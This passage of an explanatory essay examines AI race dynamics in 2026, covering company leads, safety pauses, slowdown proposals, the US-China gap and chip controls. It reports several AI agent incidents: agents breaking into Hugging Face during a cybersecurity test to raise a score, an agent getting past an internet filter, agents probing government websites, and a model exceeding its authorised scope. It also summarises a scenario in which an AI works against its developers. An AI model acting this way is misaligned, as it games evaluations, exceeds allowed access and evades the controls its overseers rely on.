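The gap between companies in September 2026 was also small. Epoch scored OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at 167 and the runner-up at 165. The best score had been rising by about 14 points a year, so the lead in time was

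2 points ÷ 14 points per year ≈ 0.14 years, or about seven weeks.

This figure is rough. If both scores are rounded to the nearest point, the true gap could be from one to three points, or from four to eleven weeks. Epoch AI also refits the whole index whenever it adds results, so an unchanged model's score can change. Developers can tune their models to do well on benchmarks, and a model with a high score may not be equally good at AI research, which matters most for who pulls ahead next. Other rankings order the models differently. At the end of September, the testing company Artificial Analysis ranked Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 first instead of GPT-6 Astra.

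The index also misses models that outsiders can't test. Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026), a republished Axios article, describes Anthropic's disclosure that unreleased Claude models had found a new way to attack recent encryption standards. It adds that many OpenAI and Anthropic employees believe their companies' strongest internal models are no longer safe to release. If companies keep those models to themselves, the index will compare their second-best models, and the hidden leads that Fudenberg and Koh worried about could grow.

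### What the companies held back

OpenAI and Anthropic held back models or stopped work at least six times in 2026.

| Date | Company | What it held back | Length | Trigger | Position at the time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| February to June | Anthropic | Claude Mythos, except for a limited preview | About four months | No reported incident | Several months ahead, by its own account |
| Announced 18 August | OpenAI | Some training of its latest models | Two weeks, and longer for its largest run | Its agents' attack on another company | Close to Anthropic |
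| Announced 31 August | Anthropic | External cybersecurity tests and riskier training tasks | Several weeks | Probably its models' break-ins during tests | Close to OpenAI |
| Announced by 25 September | OpenAI | Most work with its most capable models | Until it had more safeguards | An agent's escape from internet controls | First on Epoch's index |
| Reported 28 September | OpenAI | GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October | No new date reported | Poor results in internal safety tests | First on Epoch's index |
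| November to January | Anthropic | The start of training for its next model | At least six weeks | No incident, according to its chief executive | Near the front, exact rank unclear |

The Mythos case is the closest to what Bostrom had in mind. According to *Same Song, New Ticker*, from the sceptical newsletter Tech Trenches, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in October that the company had probably given up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead" by holding the model back. If he is right, a leader voluntarily used a large part of its lead. Anthropic made this decision before any of the three break-ins by its models that it disclosed in July, the earliest of which happened in April.

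But Amodei made this claim months afterwards, and he had an interest in making his company look responsible. Holding back a release is also different from slowing down research. If Anthropic kept using Mythos to develop its next models, it gave up sales and publicity while possibly keeping most of its technical lead.

OpenAI first paused training after its agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, in July. They did so during a cybersecurity test, to get a better score. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that Altman called it the first security breach he had felt "viscerally", and said that it had forced OpenAI to pause training. On 18 August the company announced that it had stopped deployment-focused reinforcement learning for two weeks. In reinforcement learning, a model practises tasks and learns from its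 successes. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* adds that the company kept its largest planned run on hold until 28 August.

OpenAI didn't visibly lose its position because of the pause. It began releasing GPT-6 Astra on 3 September and went to the top of Epoch's index. Anthropic was also cutting back at about the same time. It announced on 31 August that it had stopped external cybersecurity evaluations and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks. Neither company therefore gave the other much chance to pull ahead, although they had not agreed to stop together.

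On 20 September, according to the Press Trust of India, an agent in an OpenAI training run got past a filter on its internet access and questioned an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped that run and then paused all other training, testing and tool use for its most capable models. The Associated Press instead connected the pause with incidents over the summer in which OpenAI's agents had probed American government websites. OpenAI said it would resume training only when it was confident that it had additional safeguards.

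On 28 September Reuters, citing the *Wall Street Journal*, reported that OpenAI had also shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests. At the time, OpenAI led Epoch's index by only about seven weeks, and Anthropic had released Claude Opus 5.5 six days earlier. The decision is not what one would expect from a company that cared only about staying ahead.

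These cases are evidence against the idea that a company needs a long lead before it can stop. They fit the 2013 model less well than Fudenberg and Koh's, in which a high enough hazard can make even a company with a narrow lead slow down. The break-ins may have convinced both companies that the hazard was higher than they had thought.

Commercial self-interest could also explain the summer's pauses. A company whose agents are attacking other people's computers could face lawsuits, lost customers and new regulation, so it would have reason to stop for a few weeks even if it cared only about profit. An AI that might cause a catastrophe next year gives no such immediate reason to stop. The pauses are therefore weak evidence of what these companies would do if the danger were serious but nothing had gone wrong yet.

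They also don't show that a short pause is enough. OpenAI had two weeks in August to improve its controls, and paused its largest run for longer, yet an agent escaped its restrictions again on 20 September. OpenAI may have fixed the particular weaknesses behind the Hugging Face attack, but the fourth step from a lead to a safer outcome, using the extra time to make AI safer, had at least partly failed.

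### Anthropic's six weeks

Anthropic's delay in November is a better test, because Amodei denied that any incident had caused it. On 30 November he published *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, a sequel to an essay from September. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes a passage in which he wrote that Anthropic had postponed its next model's pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, from November to January. The company wanted time to improve the model's alignment (how reliably it behaves as intended) and to protect its weights, the learned numbers that a thief would need in order to copy it.

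Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Six weeks is nearly as long as the median lead at the top of Epoch's index, which is seven weeks. But by Gan's figures, a six-week delay by one of three racing companies would lower a 75 percent chance of catastrophe only to about 74 percent, and the same delay by all three would lower it only to about 72 percent.

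Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) reports that Anthropic had also moved dozens of technical employees to safety and related work, mainly from the teams that train and run its models, and was moving more than 100 others. The company had begun to require tightly restricted computer clusters for its most sensitive models. If these transfers make Anthropic's safety work faster, a month of delay is worth more than it is in Fudenberg and Koh's model, where the speed of safety work is fixed. However, the company continued small-scale research. It may delay the training run further if it is not satisfied in January.

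Outsiders can't check most of this. Tech Trenches points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original schedule or will see when training starts. The newsletter still believes that Anthropic did change its schedule, because the company had already disclosed a delay of more than a month to investors in its 26 October prospectus, where a false statement would carry legal risk. The prospectus also listed as a risk that safety measures could slow Anthropic's progress relative to competitors.

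The delay also did Anthropic little harm in the short term. It released Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November, ten days before its shares began trading, and the shares rose by about 7 percent on the day the essay came out. Tech Trenches notes that index funds had to buy the stock that day, so the essay may not explain the rise. Anthropic has made a more immediate sacrifice by pausing the general release of new frontier models until it gets better at detecting misuse. *Skynet With A Press Office* (Freedom Bunker, 2026), a hostile account, reports that pause and also says that Google had released four Gemini 4 models since mid-October.

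Amodei presents decisions like these as part of a "race to the top", in which a company makes good practices attractive enough for its rivals to copy. When recruits join because of a responsible practice, he tells them to say so to the companies they turned down. He claims that once a few have done this, those companies become much more interested in the practice. The blogger thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, likes the effect but thinks Anthropic also encourages its rivals to race towards superintelligence by racing there itself. He adds that a company can set an example from second place, as Amodei admits. If so, Anthropic needs to be close enough to the front for people to want to work there, but it doesn't need a lead.

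### Calls to slow down together

In July 2026 about 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed a short statement, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They warned that automated AI research might speed up progress beyond anyone's ability to understand or control it, and that each company and country was under intense pressure not to slow down alone. They asked the United States government to support an international effort to build the technical and governance tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development", but did not ask for a pause.

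The signatories included Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, and Jared Kaplan, an Anthropic co-founder. According to thezvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, both companies endorsed the statement. John Schulman, chief scientist of a smaller company, Thinking Machines, wanted the laboratories to start designing such tools themselves before the government got involved.

Amodei went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 12 September. Alberto, in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, summarises the plan in three stages. Independent evaluators would first work inside AI companies, then laboratories in the United States and other democracies would coordinate, and eventually countries including China would too. Anthropic committed to admitting evaluators, and Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same. Elon Musk of xAI and Demis Hassabis of Google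 DeepMind also expressed support. Berkowitz (2026) reports in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* that the four biggest laboratories all endorsed a slower pace within nine hours.

It is hard to know how much these endorsements mean. Axios compared the laboratories' position to a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does, although both would prefer that neither raced. Promises don't help there unless somebody can enforce them. In the middle region of Fudenberg and Koh's model, each company is willing to pace if it expects its rival to pace, so a believable promise could be enough. Amodei and Altman spoke as if they were in this more hopeful position, but a company in a prisoner's dilemma might say the same things and keep racing.

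Embedded evaluators could help make the promises believable, provided rivals quickly heard what they found. According to Mynavi News, the law Amodei wants would give evaluators nearly the same access as employees so that they could verify a company's safety measures.

*AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (Huamani and Chan, 2026) listed competition at home and abroad, the pursuit of profit, and opposition from President Trump as the obstacles. Anthropic and OpenAI were both preparing to sell shares to the public, though OpenAI said it would not do so that year while it continued its safety work.

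Trump rejected a slowdown but accepted a voluntary agreement. On 29 September six companies, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Musk's xAI, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which provides for internal controls, an external auditor and a committee of each company's board. After a meeting on 3 December, the White House announced dates for carrying it out, which Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* lists:

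- By 31 December 2026, each company is to form an internal team, hire an external auditor and announce how it will monitor its models, in particular to stop them from entering computer systems in unexpected ways.
- By 31 January 2027, each company is to have minimum standards for its internal controls, and will aim to have had an independent board committee review its compliance.

These measures respond to the summer's break-ins and could prevent some similar ones, but they don't address Gan's objection that the accord does not limit each company's speed.

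By the end of November, eleven weeks after Amodei's first essay, no new laws had passed. In his second essay, Amodei then asked Congress to require risk assessments, independent audits and embedded evaluators, and to let the government block training or release. He also proposed that a company wait 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger new model to improve the next one. Ya Libnan reports that on the same day Altman and his co-founder Greg Brockman called for shared limits on how far AI may surpass people, and for each laboratory to prove its safeguards before crossing the next threshold.

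The waiting period shows why Amodei wants a law. Anthropic is already trying a version in which it waits 14 days after training a new frontier model before using it for research on making later models more capable. Safety research is exempt. A company with a seven-week lead can wait two weeks and still be ahead. But 60 to 90 days is longer than the median model has led Epoch's index, so a company that waited that long alone would often fall behind before the wait ended. If a law made every company wait, their order would stay roughly the same.

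The limits that Altman and Brockman want would affect the order more. The leader would reach each threshold first and have to stop there until it had proved that its safeguards worked, while its rivals caught up. The limits would therefore force the leader to use its lead for safety.

David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's council on science and technology, dismissed Amodei's plan as "regulatory capture", meaning rules that large companies use to keep out small ones. He argued that big laboratories can absorb the costs and that developers of many small models cannot. According to Mynavi News, however, Amodei wants the law to apply only to companies with models at or near the frontier. The costs to small developers could be a problem if it covered everyone.

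Other critics think the plan is too weak. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* reports that Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill to ban AI too powerful for people to control. Amodei rejects a full pause as "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because he thinks authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first. He estimates that the leading American companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models, so he cannot accept a delay much longer than that unless China slows down too.

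## The United States' lead over China

According to Amodei, the gap between American and Chinese models limits how long AI development can be delayed. If American companies slowed down together, they could use that time for safety work. The gap gives them more time than any single company's lead would, but it also gives a rival government more reason for alarm.

### The case for a national lead

Aschenbrenner made the best-known version of the argument in *Situational Awareness* (2024). He expects an "intelligence explosion", in which AI systems take over AI research and improve within months from roughly human level to far beyond it. He argues that the United States might have to delay by six months during this period, or move much of its computing power to safety research, to be sure that it could control what it was building. With a two-year lead, it could use part of its lead to do so,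 but with a two-month lead it would almost certainly race for fear that China would finish first.

This is Bostrom's argument applied to countries instead of teams, but Aschenbrenner also wants the lead for military reasons. He cites the Gulf War of 1991, in which an American-led coalition with weapons 20 to 30 years ahead of Iraq's won the ground war in 100 hours and lost 292 people. He thinks a lead of one to three years in superintelligence could be just as decisive, because AI would do decades of military research in a few years. He doesn't want the Chinese Communist Party to have that advantage.

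In his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei similarly argued that denying chips and chipmaking equipment to authoritarian states would give democracies a buffer that they could use to build AI more carefully.

American officials rarely talk as if they would use a lead over China to slow down for safety. Arbel and Tokson (2026), in *The AI Race Isn't Real*, quote Vice President Vance's worry that if America paused for safety, its people could end up "enslaved" to Chinese AI. They also quote Pete Hegseth, the head of the Defense Department, who said of military AI that the risks of moving too slowly outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment. Officials who believe this would use a longer lead to get further ahead. A serious accident might change their minds, and it would then matter a great deal whether the lead was two years or two months.

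### How far behind China is

Epoch AI measures the gap as the time between an American model first reaching a score on its Capabilities Index and a Chinese model matching it. In January 2026 it reported that Chinese models had trailed by an average of 7 months since 2023, with gaps ranging from 4 to 14 months. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, looked only at cybersecurity tasks. In July 2026 it found that two leading Chinese open-weight models, which anyone can download, were 4 to 7 months behind. The AI Futures Project estimates a gap of 4 to 8 months, and Amodei estimates 6 to 12.

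Like the comparisons between companies, these measurements leave out unreleased models, which Chinese companies may also have. The British result covers one skill, so it is weak evidence of how far behind Chinese models are at AI research, the skill that would matter most in an intelligence explosion.

The gap also depends on what the follower has to copy. Aschenbrenner noted that Yi-Large, a Chinese model that seemed about as good as GPT-4, came out more than a year after GPT-4. But the Chinese company DeepSeek needed only four months to follow OpenAI's o1, the first model to reason at length before answering.

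A government planning a pause would need to know how long China would take to reach today's American level if American companies stopped advancing. The measurements above instead show how long ago American models were as good as Chinese models are now. The AI Futures Project guesses that China would need about a year to catch up. Aschenbrenner's six-month delay would use up nearly all of a seven-month lead, but only half of a year-long catch-up time.

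### Slowing the follower

Since October 2022 the United States has restricted sales to China of advanced AI chips and the equipment for making them. A guide to the latest rule by the law firm Morrison Foerster, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), describes the aim as limiting the computing power Chinese companies can get to develop and run frontier models. If the controls work, they extend the United States' lead by slowing China's progress.

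A simple calculation can convert a shortage of chips into a delay in months. Suppose that leading developers' computing power doubles every six months, and that better algorithms also double what they can do with a given amount of computing power every six months. Their effective computing power then doubles every three months.

| Chinese company's position | Doublings behind | Time behind |
|---|---|---|
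| A quarter of the chips, same algorithms | 2 | 6 months |
| Same chips, algorithms a year old | 2 | 6 months |
| A quarter of the chips, algorithms a year old | 4 | 12 months |

Chip controls therefore delay the follower much less if it can copy algorithms. Aschenbrenner thought that if American laboratories kept their algorithms secret, the advantage could within a few years equal that of having a computing cluster 10 or even 100 times larger. At the pace assumed here, secrecy alone would then give a lead of 10 to 20 months.

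The American government has both loosened and tightened the controls. Around the end of 2025 it allowed Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, to sell its second-tier H200 chip to China in exchange for 25 percent of the revenue, according to The Business Times' *Nvidia’s scandal gives US Congress the mandate to lock in export controls*. In November 2026 the Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the H200 was still the most advanced chip China could buy, but that Chinese companies had ordered few because they were trying to develop their own, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. Nvidia has since told investors that it no longer sells the chip under licence, according to Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia*.

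Chinese companies can also rent chips in other countries' data centres. A rule that took effect on 19 November requires a licence to supply advanced chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if it gives companies with Chinese headquarters or parents more than a set amount of computing power. The limit equals about 750 of Nvidia's H100 or H200 chips, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026), while leading American developers use hundreds of thousands. Exporters also need a licence to ship such chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, unless the buyer is an American company that meets reporting requirements. Data centres that already serve Chinese companies above the limit have 90 days to get a licence.

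Smuggling weakens the controls too. On 1 December Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, conceded under oath that some of the company's chips had ended up in China, though he denied that Nvidia had knowingly sold restricted chips to a customer it expected to divert them. That week congressional leaders agreed to add three bills to the annual defence bill, which Congress had not yet passed. The Standard's *Nvidia faces new congressional push to curb China's access to AI chips* explains what each would do:

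- The AI Overwatch Act would give Congress a larger role in reviewing changes to the export rules, which would make them harder to loosen.
- The Chip Security Act would make chipmakers track where their advanced processors are.
- The Match Act would press allies such as the Netherlands and Japan to stop selling China chipmaking equipment and servicing what it has.

The main argument against the export controls is that keeping Nvidia out of China gives Huawei, its Chinese competitor, a protected market in which to improve. The United States would gain time now but face a stronger rival later. Aschenbrenner admired the controls but also thought China could get by with older manufacturing methods. Making the processor accounted for less than 5 percent of the cost of an Nvidia chip, so even if older methods tripled that expense, the chip would cost at most about 10 percent more. The harder problem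 for China is making enough chips. Bessent thinks China is probably many years behind, but he was defending his own government's policy.

Export controls that work for five years and then fail could still be enough for a safety plan if the dangerous period falls within those five years. If that period comes later, the controls could leave the United States with a shorter lead over a more self-sufficient China when it needs a long one.

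### How a lead leaks away

The law professors Arbel and Tokson argue that when a leading developer speeds up, it often speeds up its competitors too. In 2017, Google published the design of the transformer, the type of network behind today's language models, and OpenAI used it to overtake Google. DeepSeek built smaller versions of R1 on Llama, a model Meta had released openly. Meta then reportedly set up teams to work out how DeepSeek had done so well.

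Even if a leader keeps its model's design secret, a follower can gain some of the model's capability without repeating the research. In a process called distillation, the follower sends the leader's model a large number of questions and trains its own model on the answers. According to Arbel and Tokson, Anthropic found that DeepSeek and two other Chinese companies, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, had collected more than 16 million exchanges with its models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. A company can block such accounts when it finds them, but it can't sell a model without letting people see the answers.

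Rivals can learn from a release even if they copy nothing. OpenAI said little about how o1 worked, but o1's success showed other companies that training a model to reason at length was worth the money, and they moved researchers to the problem. The Soviet Union benefited in the same way from knowing that an atomic bomb would work.

Theft could shorten a lead more than anything else. Aschenbrenner thought that a spy could explain the key algorithms in an hour-long call, and that a country that stole the weights of an automated AI researcher could immediately start its own intelligence explosion. If that country were also less cautious than the leader, it might complete its intelligence explosion first.

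Some technological leads have lasted for decades. Arbel and Tokson mention stealth aircraft and the machines that print the most advanced chips, both of which depend on factories and on skills that are hard to write down. This suggests that the United States can keep an advantage in chips for longer than one in algorithms. It is also a reason against racing to get ahead, since much of what the leader discovers will soon help the follower.

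### Two endings to one story

In *AI 2027* (2025), a scenario by Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues at the AI Futures Project, China steals the weights of a powerful model from a fictional American company, OpenBrain, early in 2027. The scenario splits into two endings in October, when China is only about two months behind and OpenBrain's researchers find signs that their newest AI is working against them.

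In one ending, the people in charge decide that they must keep their lead, so they apply quick fixes and carry on. The AI designs a successor that serves the AI's own aims, the successor strikes a bargain with its Chinese counterpart, and the AIs eventually kill almost everyone. In the other ending, OpenBrain shuts the suspect model down, goes back to an earlier one, and builds new systems whose reasoning people can read. The American government gives OpenBrain its domestic rivals' computing power so that China doesn't overtake it. The United States ends up with a superintelligence that people control, and reaches an agreement with China.

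The lead is the same length in both endings, but they differ in whether the leader uses it for safety work and whether that work succeeds in the time available. The scenario is not evidence of what would happen, because its writers chose the outcomes. They could as easily have written a pause in which the researchers learned nothing, or one that let China win. The scenario is useful for showing what a government would have to do to make two months enough, such as taking over most of the country's AI computing power at short notice.

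### A lead that invites sabotage

If a large enough lead would let one country dominate the others, the others have a reason to prevent that lead. Dan Hendrycks, an AI safety researcher, Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, and Alexandr Wang, who then ran the data company Scale AI, developed this argument in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025). A rival that sees the United States close to superintelligence has to fear that the Americans will either use the system to dominate everyone else or lose control of it and put everyone in danger. In both cases the rival would want to interfere. It could start with spying and covert sabotage of training runs, then move on to open cyberattacks on data centres or their power supply, and finally to bombing them.

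Hendrycks and colleagues call the resulting standoff "mutual assured AI malfunction", after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. They think it could keep the peace because a country that expects sabotage has little to gain from racing for dominance. They want governments to make the standoff more stable, for example by building data centres far from cities and making clear what would provoke an attack.

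Even a rival with a motive for this kind of deterrence has to notice the project in time, which is hard if the final advance takes weeks and happens inside an ordinary company's data centres. It also has to destroy enough to matter, and the developer may keep copies of its model in many places. Nobody has agreed on how much progress is too much, whereas with nuclear weapons everyone can tell when a missile has landed. The leader will ignore the threat if it isn't credible, and carrying it out may start a war.

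In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue that the assumptions behind the case for racing are also reasons against it. The case assumes that superintelligence would give a decisive military advantage and that governments know this. If both are true, they argue, China would see an American project as a threat to its survival and might attack it. Statements by the project's supporters make it look more threatening. They point out that in 2024 Amodei called for democracies to use AI to achieve "robust military superiority", and hoped for an "eternal 1991", the year the United States was left as the only superpower.

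Better security does not remove the problem. It would stop Chinese spies from stealing the work and erasing the lead, but it would leave China with only force as a way to avoid falling behind. Katzke and Futerman see just three ways for the United States to avoid a serious risk of war, and they find a problem with each. The first is that China doesn't understand what superintelligence means, but then the United States would have no reason to hurry. The second is that the project stays secret, which would be difficult because it would need enormous data centres and amounts of power. The third is that China thinks it has a good chance of winning the race, but this requires a race so close that nobody has time for safety. On this view, a larger lead would give the United States more time for safety but also give China more reason to attack.

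Aschenbrenner accepts that the incentives for a first strike will be "tremendous" and that a rival might try sabotage as a last resort. He proposes that once the United States is clearly going to win, it should offer China a share of the benefits and a promise not to interfere in its affairs. But China would have to believe a promise it could no longer enforce, when its only other option was to attack. An earlier offer would be easier to believe, but the United States would have less to bargain with.

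The United States never bombed the Soviet atomic project during its own atomic monopoly, which gives some reason to doubt that China would attack American data centres. A Chinese attack would also risk nuclear war, and the Chinese government would have to take that risk based on a forecast. However, Katzke and Futerman cite a war game about advanced AI in which the countries that fell behind regularly ended up in direct military conflict with the leader. This is weak evidence, because players in a game risk nothing real. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* suggests a more familiar route to war, in which an AI race makes a crisis over Taiwan more likely to escalate.

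### How much trust restraint would take

Katzke and Futerman think that governments can avoid the race because it is a trust dilemma, not a prisoner's dilemma. In a trust dilemma each side prefers to hold back if the other will. They illustrate this with made-up payoffs:

| | China holds back | China races |
|---|---|---|
| **United States holds back** | 10 each | United States 0, China 2 |
| **United States races** | United States 2, China 0 | 1 each |

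If the United States thinks that China will hold back with probability p, holding back is worth 10p to it and racing is worth 2p + (1 − p), or 1 + p. Holding back is better when

10p > 1 + p, or p > 1/9.

With these payoffs, the United States needs to be only about 11 percent confident that China will also show restraint. If mutual restraint were worth 3 instead of 10, it would need to be more than 50 percent confident.

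The two countries in the table are equals. Suppose instead that the United States is so far ahead that it expects to win any race, and values racing at 4 whatever China does. It would then hold back only if it were more than 40 percent confident that China would too, so in this game a lead makes the leader harder to persuade to hold back.

In another of Katzke and Futerman's examples, a larger lead instead makes it easier for the United States to wait. The United States thinks it has a 10 percent chance of losing control if it builds superintelligence. If it doesn't, it sees a 20 percent chance that China will, which it considers just as bad as losing control, so it goes ahead. But if China were so far behind that the chance was only 5 percent, the United States could wait, even without an agreement. A lead can reduce the fear of losing as well as increase the temptation to win, and these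 examples can't show which effect is stronger in a real government.

As a remedy, they propose a system to verify that neither country is building superintelligence. Aschenbrenner calls hopes for a safety treaty "fanciful". He points out that in the 1980s the United States and the Soviet Union could safely cut their nuclear arsenals because each would still have thousands of warheads if the other cheated. But if a few months' lead in AI is decisive, a country that secretly breaks a treaty could win outright.

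Katzke and Futerman reply that verification has worked before for technologies that were easy to tell apart from their civilian counterparts and were not part of the wider economy, and that a superintelligence project would meet both conditions. That looks doubtful in late 2026, because the companies closest to superintelligence sell their models to the public and develop the next ones in the same kind of data centre. Inspectors might still be able to count chips and limit the size of training runs, but they would have to do so across a commercial industry.

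### No finish line

Arbel and Tokson reject the idea that there is anything to win in an AI race. The space race ended when Americans landed on the Moon, but military AI has no such endpoint, and new weapons have always spread to other countries that could build them. They argue that a country could win permanently only by conquering its rival, destroying its ability to do AI research, or threatening it with annihilation, so politicians who talk of winning are either promising a temporary advantage or proposing one of these measures.

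If AI can improve itself, a small lead might grow into an unbeatable one. Arbel and Tokson doubt this, because returns to research usually diminish and because progress will come to depend on hardware and electricity, where China may have the advantage. They expect a follower to catch up soon after its own systems begin to improve themselves. But if growth is fast enough, the leader could do a lot with its advantage before then, and Arbel and Tokson accept that the advantages of superintelligence could be enormous.

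Their argument is a weaker objection to the view that a lead gives time for safety work. A leader that wants six months to test a dangerous system needs to be ahead only for those six months. If there really is no finish line, using up a lead also does less harm, because a country that lets its rival draw level has lost nothing permanent. The people most likely to refuse a pause are those who believe that whoever leads on a certain day will lead forever.

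Talk of a race may also help to create one, because each country sees the other's investment as a threat and invests more in response. *Against Aschenbrenner* likewise argues that *Situational Awareness* makes the dangerous world it describes more likely by presenting AI as a matter of national survival. Aschenbrenner would answer that the Chinese government was bound to notice AI once companies were earning huge sums from it and building enormous data centres. Commercial competition was probably inevitable, but it is less clear that both governments had to treat AI as a contest for survival.

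### Whether a lead helps agreement

Both countries might gain from an agreement to go slowly, but a lead changes what each would accept. Suppose a safe outcome is worth 100 points, racing brings a 40 percent chance of a disaster that leaves both with nothing, and the winner of a race takes everything. If the two are level, each can expect 30 points from racing, and both would gladly take half of a safe 100. If one has a 90 percent chance of winning, it can expect 54 points and its rival 6. The leader will refuse an equal split, though both would still gain if the leader got 70 points and its rival 30.

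An agreement is still possible when one country leads, but the terms would be unequal, and the follower may refuse terms that keep it in second place. The Soviet Union rejected the Baruch Plan when only the United States had the bomb. If the lead also lets the leader race more safely, the two sides gain less from an agreement. With a 10 percent risk of disaster, an agreement would save only 10 points for them to share, compared with 40 before. A follower that expects to catch up also has a reason to wait, since it would get better terms later.

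The talks between the United States and China have not yet addressed the speed of AI development. In September 2026, officials held a first dialogue on AI as part of their trade negotiations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). At a summit in Washington that month, Presidents Trump and Xi agreed to continue the dialogue and set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents. InfoCom's *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026) noted that the White House gave no starting date for the channel and did not say which incidents it would cover or what each side would have to disclose.

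In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, said that each government would first have to make its own companies report serious incidents, and the two would then have to agree on which ones to pass on. Chris McGuire, a former American security official, said in the same article that September's limited results might be close to the most the relationship allowed. In his view, the United States is ahead, but China is close enough to believe it can catch up, which complicates any talks about cooperation.

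Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Before the meeting, Bessent said the dialogue was meant to prevent misunderstandings, share good practice in testing advanced models, keep human judgement in control and establish the incident channel, according to Mint's *Trump's Treasury Secretary*. Afterwards, Bessent announced that the two presidents had agreed that people should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, and that no major operation should begin without them. This goes further than a 2024 statement by Xi and President Biden, which covered only the decision to use nuclear weapons. TVN24's *Trump i Xi porozumieli się w sprawie AI* reports that Trump said he and Xi had also agreed to create some common safety mechanisms, but it gives no details.

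None of these commitments would slow either country down. Bessent said that the military agreement had nothing to do with competition, and that American laboratories needed to keep their lead because it was the best defence against dangerous Chinese models. According to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026), Trump opposed global AI rules in Shenzhen while Xi called for the two countries to coordinate on safety. One would expect this if the leading country sees less need for an agreement than the country behind it. But Trump also opposes strict rules at home, so he might have said the same if the United States were behind.

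The United States was also trying to lengthen its lead while it was talking to China. It announced its restrictions on rented chips three days before the Shenzhen meeting, and China's commerce ministry threatened countermeasures, according to HeadTopics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC*. China still went ahead with the meeting, and its official account of the meeting didn't mention chips. So a modest agreement on safety can survive new efforts to hold the follower back, at least for a few weeks. An agreement to limit the speed of development would be much harder to maintain, because China would have to give up its chance to catch up while the United States was still restricting its chip supply.

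The Straits Times reports in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* that the two presidents expect to meet again in Miami in December. Their trade truce runs until 10 January 2027. If Congress passes the three chip bills in the meantime, China's response will show whether it values the dialogue enough to keep talking while American law makes it harder for China to catch up.

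## The proposal for a single Western project, and the danger of one actor too far ahead

A government could get American companies to slow down together by merging them into a single project. The merged project would have no Western rival to overtake it, and pooling the companies' chips might also put it further ahead of China. The government would be creating a large lead on purpose.

Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) reviews the arguments for and against merging Western AGI projects into one. Forethought, a research nonprofit that studies the transition to very advanced AI, calls the piece a rough research note. It finds the overall effect very unclear, but guesses that a merger would probably do more harm than good because it would concentrate power.

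### What a merger would change

The clearest benefit of a single project would be less racing between Western companies. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) gives a reason to think this could matter a lot. In its model, as in Dziuda's argument, companies race because a catastrophe would hit them even if they held back, and making the catastrophe larger doesn't stop them.

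Suppose that the first company to deploy a powerful AI gains 10 points, and that deploying it brings a 20 percent chance of a catastrophe in which everyone loses 100. A company that expects its rival to deploy faces an average loss of 20 points from that risk whether or not it goes first. Going first leaves it at −10 instead of −20, so it goes first. Without a rival, it would wait, because deploying would average −10 and waiting would leave it at 0.

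The pauses at OpenAI and Anthropic in 2026 suggest that real companies are less single-minded than this. Forethought also expects a merger to help less than it first appears, because teams inside the project could still race each other, and a government could regulate separate companies instead of merging them. Competition can also improve safety, since companies look for faults in each other's systems and publish safety research to seem more responsible than their rivals.

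The effect on racing with China could go either way. Pooled chips might lengthen the American lead and so give the project more time to pause, but Forethought lists several things that could cancel this out:

- China might merge its own projects in response, perhaps more efficiently.
- A large government project would probably be more bureaucratic and less inventive.
- China might try to slow the project down, for example by blockading Taiwan, where most advanced chips come from.
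- If the government had justified the merger by the need to beat China, its leaders would find it politically harder to pause.

The last of these is a particular problem for Bostrom's argument, because the project would have a longer lead but be less willing to use it.

A single project would probably be harder to steal from. It would have fewer systems that could fail, more money to spend on security and better access to government protection. But it would also be a more tempting target, and attacks might come earlier, before its defences were ready. If it grew large enough, it could have more staff and buildings to protect than the separate companies would have. Forethought concludes that a merger is more likely to keep dangerous models away from less capable thieves than from China, which has the skill and the strongest motive to steal them.

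Forethought is most worried about concentrated power. With no competitors, a single project would control more resources, and fewer outsiders would have the expertise to notice wrongdoing. It would have less reason to sell its best systems, so everyone else would have weaker AI. It would work more closely with the US government, since a president can pay closer attention to one project than to five. Today the companies and the government can check each other to some extent, but a merger would make them less independent.

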